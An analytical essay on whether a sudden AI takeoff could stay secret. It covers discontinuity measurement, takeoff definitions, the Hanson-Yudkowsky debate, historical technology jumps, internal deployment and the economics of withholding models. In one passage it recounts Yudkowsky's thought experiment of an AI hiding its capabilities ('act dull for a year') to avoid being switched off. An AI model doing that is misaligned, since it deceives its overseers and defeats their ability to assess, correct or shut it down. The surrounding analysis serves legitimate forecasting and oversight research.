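# Would a sudden AI breakthrough stay secret, and who would want to speed up a takeoff?

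## What it means for an AI advance to be sudden and secret

The companies that build the most capable AI systems increasingly use them in-house to help develop the next ones. Outsiders know about this work mostly from what the companies choose to tell them. Suppose one of these companies finds that its newest internal model does a month of research in a day. Within a week, the people who ran the test know, and so do the executives they told. Other employees may have noticed only that a lot of chips are suddenly busy. Six months later, almost any number of people could know. The company may have announced the result at a launch event, sent a regulator a confidential memo, or lost a researcher to a rival. It's also possible that nobody else has learned of it.

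Writers on AI have argued about sudden advances since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. The disagreement is partly about how technology develops and partly about what the words mean. People have used "sudden" for several different things, and "secret" is ambiguous too, because a company can hide one fact about a model while publishing another.

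### Lumps and discontinuities

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large packages rather than the many small ones seen in most fields, and he thinks lumpy progress is rare. A lumpy gain is a large share of progress that comes in a single step, from one innovation or project. A team that makes a big enough lumpy gain might get a long lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability.

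A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend on some measure of progress, whatever its cause. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many extra years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Five years ago a technology stood at 600 units and was improving by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 190 units would have taken 95 years at the old pace, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts anything above ten years as substantial and anything above a hundred as large. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a jump of a bit over five years in the strength of chess programs in 2007.

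The answer depends heavily on the trend chosen. The Monday model works about thirty times as fast as the company's researchers did without AI. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that AI tools had doubled the speed of research from its pre-AI level over the previous two years. If the trend is a straight line, the tools were adding half the pre-AI speed each year, and the jump from 2 to 30 times that speed equals 56 years of progress. If the trend is exponential, with a doubling every two years, the same jump takes just under four doublings, or just under eight years, which falls short of the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgement and leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases.

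If a company works in secret for five years at exactly the old pace and then shows everything at once, the calculation gives a discontinuity of zero because it subtracts those five years. This is true even if the audience is very surprised.

A discontinuity in progress can occur without a lump, or single large innovation. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the first atomic bomb as an example. One project combined many small improvements that added nothing to the explosive yield individually but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

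### Takeoff and self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, calls minutes to days fast, months or years moderate, and decades or centuries slow, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*. So a four-month takeoff is fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but only moderate for Bostrom. For questions about secrecy, it makes sense to call days to months fast and years or longer slow, since few governments could pass and enforce a law within months.

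The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". People now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly, for systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build entirely new ones, whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion, which the older debate called "foom", is when recursive self-improvement sustains its own acceleration. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that anyone who assumes the loop would explode rather than peter out needs to defend that assumption separately.

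Bostrom put the mechanism into a small equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The important moment, which Bostrom calls crossover, comes when the system itself supplies most of the effort. Before then, the feedback can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. If Google makes web search 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. A model that does a month of research in a day creates much stronger feedback, but the thirtyfold speed may not last if recalcitrance rises, for example because each further improvement needs weeks of experiments on scarce chips.

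### Two kinds of jump

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes two hypotheses that have been called "hard takeoff", neither of which implies the other. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Under "sudden emergence", AI systems stay mostly inconsequential for years, and then one suddenly becomes extremely capable. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* paraphrases this as a discontinuity on the way to AGI rather than after it. Under "explosive aftermath", AGI may arrive gradually or abruptly, and very rapid growth follows.

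The Monday discovery could fit either account. If the previous model had needed two days for the same month of research, the discovery was one more step in progress that was already fast. If the previous model could barely help with research at all, the ability emerged suddenly, and an explosion may or may not follow. An explosion also doesn't require a discontinuity. AI Impacts notes that each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the last, although the whole could look like a jump to people living through it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* adds that a takeoff could be fast and still follow earlier trends, with no group far ahead of the others and no AI feedback loop driving it.

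A jump in capability is also different from a jump in effects on the world. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that takeoff speed means how quickly the systems' intelligence changes, and that the image of an explosion misleads people into picturing social upheaval. He also claims that a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more skill. Unlike the distinction between capability and effects, that claim depends on the designers having given the systems the right values.

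Yet the best-known definition of a slow takeoff is based on economic effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. (It now doubles about every 25 years.) According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replies partly that output is a poor measure of AI progress. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work, so the progress behind them would not show up in output. Steady progress can also have effects that look abrupt. The essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same.

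The choice of test can also make progress look sudden. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites research on abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. When the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer, rather than only whether it answered correctly, the sharp transitions became smooth improvement. A company could therefore believe it had made a sudden breakthrough when a finer test would have shown months of gradual progress, and outsiders could not run that test without access to the model.

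### Hidden from whom, and what

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out publicly available models that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. The wider meaning suits the question of secrecy better. Companies often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which refuses no request, for their own researchers, and customers who know the public version may have little idea what the internal one can do.

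When a company sells a product, users report on it, researchers test it and competitors take it apart, whether or not the company wants them to. Kwon and Casper argue that a system used only internally produces no such evidence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to the AI research community. A company can still tell some outsiders about these systems while keeping them secret from others.

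- The public, with its journalists and independent researchers, normally finds out what a model can do by trying it. Without a release it has only announcements and leaks.
- Regulators may receive reports that the public never sees. Kwon and Casper's complaint is that they cannot reliably establish for themselves which internal systems exist, how capable these are or what they do all day.
- Rivals care about the news for what it tells them to attempt. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research.
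- Foreign intelligence services do not wait for a press release. A state that has broken into the company's network may know more than the company's own government does.
- Most of the company's staff can be in the dark as well. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are, and whether access comes in tiers.
- Last come the owners, meaning the people who built the model and run it. Yudkowsky's scenario has an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and that would need 800 to build a decisive weapon. If it expects people to switch it off once they understand this, its best plan is to act dull for a year. The scenario is a thought experiment, but it means that even the company's own test on Monday might understate what the model can do.

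A company can hide the method behind an AI advance, which is the training technique or insight that made the model better, or the capability, which is what the model can do. The model's existence is a separate secret that matters early, because competitors would like to hear about a new training run long before any release. A company can also hide an incident, such as a theft of the model or an unauthorised action by it, even when everyone knows the model exists.

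A capability can become publicly known before the model is released or rivals can copy the method. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely in-house in the later stages of its development and published detailed benchmark results, including a marked leap in cyber capabilities, before releasing it. During that interval, outsiders knew of the capability but could not use the model, and rivals could not have learned how to build one from the benchmark scores. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had become, on average, four times as productive with the model. That is well short of the Monday model's factor of thirty, and a fourfold gain in staff productivity does not make the whole research programme advance four times as fast.

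The disclosure lag is the time from when a capability first exists or an incident occurs to when a particular outside group learns of it. The definition specifies a group because the lag can differ between groups. In the Monday case, it might be two days for a foreign spy, three months for a regulator and a year for the public.

### Why secrecy bears on takeoff speed

People argue about the speed of takeoff largely because they want to know how much warning there will be. According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was happening before the situation became desperate, leaving time to test weaker systems and involve governments. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI would arrive while the conventional view was still that it was thirty years away.

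This reasoning assumes that people can see the takeoff while it happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for preferring a slow takeoff relies heavily on that assumption. They expect concern about safety to spread through society, perhaps multiplying the work on it hundreds of times over, because people would see that the danger was close. That requires people to know about the capability. They expect the developer to license copies for many uses, which requires a release. They expect competitors to have time to bring alternatives up to speed, which requires them to be able to copy the method or find their own. A slow takeoff that one company kept secret would still give that company's safety researchers more time, but it could deprive everyone else of all three benefits. If outsiders learned of a two-year takeoff after eighteen months, they would have six months left, the same as if they had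 known about a six-month takeoff from the first day.

Secrecy can also make a gradual advance look sudden. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems have no release dates to divide them into versions. A company can keep retraining them and connecting them to one another, so outsiders have no natural point at which to measure them. When a measurement is finally made, all the progress since the last one appears at once. The earliest warning would come from measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues call the indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. The companies are best placed to measure this, and the RAND authors judge that outsiders would do far worse if they tried to infer it from indirect signs. But a company that fears its competitors or regulators may not want to be the first to publish.

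## Why some expect no sudden, broad and secret advance

Robin Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers. On Overcoming Bias, he writes that this change would probably spread across the world, with many AI systems at similar levels of ability. He would therefore be surprised if a private breakthrough put one developer far ahead of everyone else. Bergal (2019) reported that he then thought human-level AI was a century or more away, but his argument about lumps, which he began in 2008 with an imaginary company, doesn't depend on the date.

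### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange. In the first, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson starts by observing that people use tools to make better tools. Sometimes this forms a loop, in which each kind of tool helps improve the next. If the loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, but these bursts usually end soon. Hanson counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

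UberTool Corp believes it has found the tools for another such burst. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Until then, outsiders don't know what the tools can do and can't buy them or copy the method. Hanson grants that the prize is big enough to justify investing on a tiny chance of success, but he asks what would convince an investor that there was even a tiny chance. People who fund AI companies now face the same question.

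Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He also said he would distrust an UberTool company that talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a tool would not act that way.

Hanson then chose Douglas Engelbart as the real person who had come closest to the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another. He led a skilled team on this work for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people had understood so early what computer tools would look like, and Hanson considers the conditions ideal for a takeoff driven by tools. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart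 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

Hanson doesn't think Engelbart lacked a few key ideas. He doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools.

If that is right, UberTool's secrecy works against it, because a firm that shows its tools to nobody loses the small insights that outside users would have supplied. How much it loses depends on how many insights it can produce itself. Engelbart had a small team, but a company whose AI systems do research could run thousands of copies of them, and might then have something like the large community in-house. Engelbart also showed his work in public, so his case is better evidence about whether a head start in tools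 snowballs than about whether a company can keep such a head start secret.

### What lets one competitor pull far ahead

A few days later Hanson asked, more generally, how much better the best product will be than the second best when several firms compete to make something like the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed fifteen factors that affect this gap, two of which matter most for a secret advance.

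The first is lumpy design. Product quality varies more between firms when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Suppose two firms each make a hundred small design choices, with an even chance of getting each one right, and each right choice is worth one point. About two times in three, the firms will finish within seven points of each other. If a single choice is worth all hundred points instead, then half the time only one firm gets it right and leads by a hundred points.

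The second is information leaks. The more competitors can learn about one another's efforts, the more they copy the best one, which shrinks its lead. Shared standards strengthen this effect, because firms that build in similar ways can make better use of what leaks.

Other items on the list can widen or narrow the winner's margin over the second best competitor. The margin grows when earlier wins help a firm win again, and when competitors work longer before anyone scores the results, as they might if they developed their systems in private. It shrinks when there are more competitors, and when firms need parts from each other, because the winner's gains then go to its suppliers.

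According to Hanson, the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributes this difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, and he takes it as a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky accepted all the listed factors and added several, including one that makes leaks seem less dependable. He argued that competitors are more likely to share information if they have common values and expect rewards in proportion to how well they do, and less likely if they believe they are racing to be first to a great prize. He said Engelbart could let fellow scientists have the mouse, but AI projects with different values have less reason to cooperate.

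### Multiplying three rare properties

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson writes that progress was unusually fast in the industrial revolution and the computer age but rarely came in large jumps. The foom story requires an AI to find a far faster way to improve itself, one that works across a very wide range of tasks and that one project keeps from everyone else. Hanson says that very large jumps are rare, as are techniques that improve abilities broadly and powerful techniques that stay secret for long within one project. Advances with all three properties should be rarer still.

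He gives the whole scenario much less than a 1% chance. The scenario also includes other assumptions, such as the AI becoming an agent whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, so this isn't his estimate for the three properties alone.

The conclusion depends heavily on whether the properties are related. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 advance in 20 is very lumpy, 1 in 20 is broad and 1 in 20 stays secret, and that none of these properties affects the others. The chance that an advance has all three is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000. The chance of at least one such advance in a hundred is 1 − (7,999/8,000)^100, or about 1%.

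An advance with all three properties is more likely if lumpy advances tend to be broad and companies tend to hide the ones that are. If 1 advance in 20 is lumpy, as before, but 1 in 4 lumpy advances is also broad and companies keep half of those secret, then 1/20 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 in 160, of all advances have all three properties. The chance of at least one in a hundred advances rises to about 47%. Each property could still be fairly rare among advances in general.

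There is a good reason to think that lumpiness and breadth go together in AI. A technique that made a system much better at AI research could improve everything the research was aimed at, perhaps quickly. It is harder to say whether such an advance would be more or less likely to stay secret. A company would have more to lose by revealing it, but spies and rivals would have more to gain by finding out. If 1 in 4 lumpy advances were broad but only 1 in 100 of those stayed secret, the odds of an advance being lumpy, broad and secret would return to 1 in 8,000.

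The answer also depends on what has to stay secret. A company may be able to keep a long lead by protecting its method after announcing the capability, but to surprise the public it has to hide the capability itself. If Hanson's third property covers only advances whose existence stays hidden, it excludes companies that announce a result but keep the method secret.

### Jumps in the historical record

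Hanson's first claim, that big lumps are rare, is the easiest to check against history, although the best evidence measures discontinuities rather than lumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden progress and chose measures they could find data for. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to stand out.

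They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a hundred years. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can cause jumps on several measures. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
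| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
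| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one robust jump of this size. The average trend had about one per thousand years, which would give a single trend roughly a 1% chance in any decade. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to jump, so they treat their rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Still, large robust jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in an average trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

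The table gives little support for an advance that is sudden, broad and secret. Most of the events improved one narrow ability, and some, such as building a pyramid, a bridge or the largest ship in the world, would have been hard to hide. The telegraph comes closest to a broadly useful advance, but it was public, and New Yorkers held a parade for it. The atomic bomb was a sudden advance developed in secret, but its use was narrow.

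The pattern across the other trends also supports Hanson's view. Grace separated measures of a single good feature, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well a technology does its main job. Trends in single features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. If broad measures of AI behave like those of other technologies, a lump is less likely to be broad than the second set of invented numbers assumes.

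But some of the jumps came from steady progress that was invisible on the chosen measure. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, but its range was far too short. Aeroplanes kept getting faster as their range grew, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could make a similar jump if a model learned every step of a research project except one. It might save researchers little time until it learned the missing step, and then save a great deal. Observers would see this coming if they measured each step separately instead of measuring only finished projects.

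Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957, while someone following only aeroplanes would have missed it. Secrecy matters because it can leave outsiders following the wrong trend.

A jump may also be a sign of more fast progress to come. The rate of growth changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a company that hides a jump also hides a warning that fast progress may continue.

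The study has less evidence about AI. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that beat the previous record for labelling images in 2012, was not a jump of that size either, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Both series end before today's large language models.

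### Eleven reasons AI might be different

Even if jumps are rare elsewhere, AI might be an exception. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explained that she had started collecting reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI because the debate was changing few minds. She found none of them very compelling yet. She added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff a substantial probability. The resulting AI Impacts review reached these verdicts:

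| Reason to expect a jump | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than apes with fairly similar brains | Evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans excel at | Weak, but research could revive it |
| Larger brains bring outsized gains, so more hardware should too | Developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware | Weak, but research could revive it |
| AI improves AI in a feedback loop | Such loops are common and rarely go fast or far enough to dominate | The reply wins for now |
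| Intelligence rests on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| Developers can copy a finished system cheaply | The copies replace software that was only slightly worse | Rests on a confusion |
| Finding and training a system takes far more computing than running it, so many copies could run at once | The same reply applies | Weak, though a stronger form may exist |
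| The first human-level AI starts high on some new measure | Any important ability would also show up on older, broader measures | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero, which learned several board games, was itself a jump | One case would say little about AI in general | Not investigated |
| A system that matches people at everything will far exceed them at something | People can use machines for part of a job first | Countered, unless new evidence appears |
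| Steady progress can cross a threshold where value leaps | Developers will spend more to reach it, which offsets much of the gain | Weak |
| Overtaking humans is such a threshold | People vary in skill, and the machines' advantage varies by task | Weak |

Many of these replies depend on jumps being very rare. When AI Impacts wrote them, it had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It later counted far more, so the replies are now weaker. The reply about thresholds has held up better. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

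Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, supports the reply about starting high. He finds that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that the technology then improves very quickly. If a company develops a technology in private, outsiders might never see the unimpressive first version and might first encounter the technology several versions later.

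Of AI Impacts' conclusions, the one about feedback loops is the most open to revision. AI Impacts said it would find the argument strong if someone gave good reasons to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if models based on real measurements predicted very fast growth. The productivity gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos Preview suggests that AI now contributes to its own development, but it doesn't show whether the loop would persist once the easy improvements were gone.

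### Brains, recursion and Go

Yudkowsky himself thinks human brains took over the world, and Engelbart's team did not, mainly because of what he calls recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks the way earlier gains build on each other also contributed. A better text editor helps a programmer write the next editor without changing the programmer's mind, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that does the thinking.

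Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AI systems would build on their gains any more than human teams with tools do. In its reply about apes, AI Impacts argues that evolution could probably have produced animals with chimp-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities if it had been selecting for those abilities. AI developers aim at useful abilities, so their systems should pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. People may also owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, in which case that success is a poor guide to what one isolated machine could do.

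Hanson concedes that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But he argues that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that large parts of the world grew together each time. How reassuring this is depends on the scale one cares about. Industry spread to many countries, but it started in Britain, and that early start gave Britain great power over people elsewhere.

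AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human play, provided newer evidence. Yudkowsky stressed that it played better than earlier programs despite discarding everything people knew about Go, and that its abilities grew very fast without any self-improvement. He also complained that Hanson could always say such systems were too narrow to count, and asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

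Hanson compared the program to a large earthquake. A single one shouldn't much change your estimate of how often they happen, but two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence that AI progress is lumpy. He also proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for more advances. Bigger advances tend to earn more citations, and the spread of citations is remarkably similar across academic fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, which Hanson didn't expect.

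One weakness, which he noticed himself, is that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field. Every field would then show the same spread, however large its biggest advances were. Another is that a company that hides its best method publishes no paper about it, so the advance that matters most for this question would earn no citations.

### Trends against causal models

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay answering another of Hanson's 2023 posts, argues against his use of history in general. Hanson had extrapolated from past changes in economic growth to a transition lasting roughly a decade, which he thought was long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal problems. The essay argues that predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity requires working out what the explosion would do, and that the usual length of economic transitions would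 be irrelevant. It suggests that people can probably tell which trends are relevant only after they have done the causal analysis.

In the comments, someone who is evidently Hanson replies that the critic offers only uncertainty, not another basis for estimating how fast AI will improve. The critic answers that simple designs for powerful planning systems must exist, and asks why the path to the first one should be long. But even if the design is simple, people may need many small insights to find it, which was the lesson Hanson drew from Engelbart.

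In the same exchange, Hanson says a foom requires one venture to stop others from using its key innovation, and the essay answers that a superintelligent system could build its own economy from scratch. The reply points out that the system becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown its rivals, so its superintelligence can't explain how it got ahead of them or why its owners missed its early growth. The early lead needs another explanation, such as a single large advance and a method kept secret.

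The 1957 missile suggests that both sides are partly right. People could have predicted the jump from a trend, but only if they understood why rocket speed was the trend to follow.

### Could generality itself arrive in a lump?

In Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes lumps in innovation from lumps in tasks. He was discussing a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a narrow job. One might translate, another test software, and another train new services. No single service would need enough scope to take over the world.

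Hanson quotes critics who expect unified systems to outperform separate services. Rohin Shah argues that deep learning generally works better when developers train one system on a whole task than when they assemble a system from designed parts. He thinks the separate services will come first, but that a single general agent will outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it. Another critic notes that if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them. This is a serious challenge to the argument that a sudden, broad and secret advance is unlikely because each property is rare. A large advance in shared faculties could improve many tasks at once, so it would also be broad.

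Hanson thinks that expecting a sudden, broad AI advance repeats an old mistake. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to merge each industry into a monopoly and the monopolies into a few giants, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. Firms benefit from keeping a task in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expects software to follow a similar pattern. He says that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more.

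Events have so far favoured the critics on the range of tasks one system can do. Single models now translate, write programs and describe images, which used to require separate systems. But several competing companies sell such models, so broad ability has not required one company to keep the method to itself. A developer that found the next large improvement would still have to prevent rivals from learning enough to catch up from its staff, suppliers and published results.

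## Why a developer would hide or announce a breakthrough

A company that makes a breakthrough can decide separately whether to publish the method, release the model or announce what the model can do. It will usually keep the method secret, because publishing it would help rivals more than it would help the company. The other two decisions are less obvious. Serving a model to millions of customers takes a great many chips, while announcing a result takes almost none. A company may therefore have a strong reason to withhold a model but little reason to hide what the model can do.

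Companies already face this choice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep their most capable future models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. A company could also have commercial reasons to withhold a safe model.

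### What an hour of computing is worth

The commercial case for withholding a model begins with the shortage of chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that its computing is "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic added that demand has historically exceeded what it has. So every hour of computing that it sells is an hour its own researchers can't use. Leaving safety and rivals aside for now, a company should keep its best model internal while

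value of an hour in research > sale price of the hour + value of the investor confidence that the sale brings

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed a former research scientist at a frontier company who roughly estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in salaries, because AI researchers are so expensive. If customers would pay $200,000 for the same computing, selling it would leave the company $800,000 worse off than using it for research. The sale would make sense only if the boost to investors' confidence was worth more than that.

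Customers probably pay much more than $200,000. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at most 27% of its compute spending went on paying customers. If that share applies to the whole $8.95 billion, serving them cost at most $2.4 billion, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.70. At that rate, $100,000 of computing sells for $670,000, and investor confidence worth another $330,000 would make selling the better choice. The $6.70 is an average, so the next customer might pay less.

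The $1,000,000 may also be too high. It is what the company would have paid people to do the work, and some of that work might not have been worth that much. Extra computing also helps less as a company uses more of it. Gan's baseline assumption is that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing it uses, so doubling the computing makes research only about 41% faster. On that assumption, if $100,000 of computing replaces $1,000,000 of salary today, it would replace only $500,000 once research used four times as much computing. With a sale price of $670,000, and ignoring investors, the company should move computing into research until research uses about 2.2 times as much as before, and sell the rest.

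Selling less computing would also raise its price. Gan cites estimates that, in the short run, a 1% price rise cuts demand for language-model output by just over 1%. A company that faced that demand could halve the computing it sold, charge nearly twice as much and keep almost all of its revenue. It would then have a good reason to serve only the customers who pay most and give the rest of its chips to research. A company with close competitors would lose more revenue, because its customers could switch. A company may also be unable to move some of its chips to research. Anthropic warned investors that if its needs changed, it might be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its new needs.

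The rule also leaves out the developer's lead over its rivals. Rival AI companies would pay well for a model that replaces expensive researchers, perhaps close to the full $1,000,000, but the sale would speed up their research as well. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a winner-takes-all race in which the companies furthest ahead in automating their researchers are best able to extend their lead, and argues that companies may cut back external releases for this reason. If leads grow like this, an hour of the model's research is worth more than the salaries it saves. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) uses "incentive flip" for the point at which keeping such a model becomes more valuable than selling it.

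The available accounts don't show a clear industry-wide shift in computing from customers to research. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. Anthropic spent at least 62% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Those figures include free users, so research may not account for all of the rise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more direct measure comparing the computing that a company's models use for its own work with the computing they use for customers.

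### What 25 AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, and asked what companies would do with models that could significantly speed up AI research. They had invited 182 people. They found seven of the interviewees through a search of published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

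Field read the transcripts, labelled the recurring reasons, and grouped the labels into themes. To classify each person's overall position, the team gave Anthropic's model Claude one anonymised transcript at a time. Claude had to choose one of four codes (expects internal use, expects public release, uncertain or conditional, or no clear position) and support its choice with quotations.

Twenty interviewees had views clear enough to classify. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it depended on things like the company's culture or government action. The interviewees generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public and customers, though not necessarily from the government.

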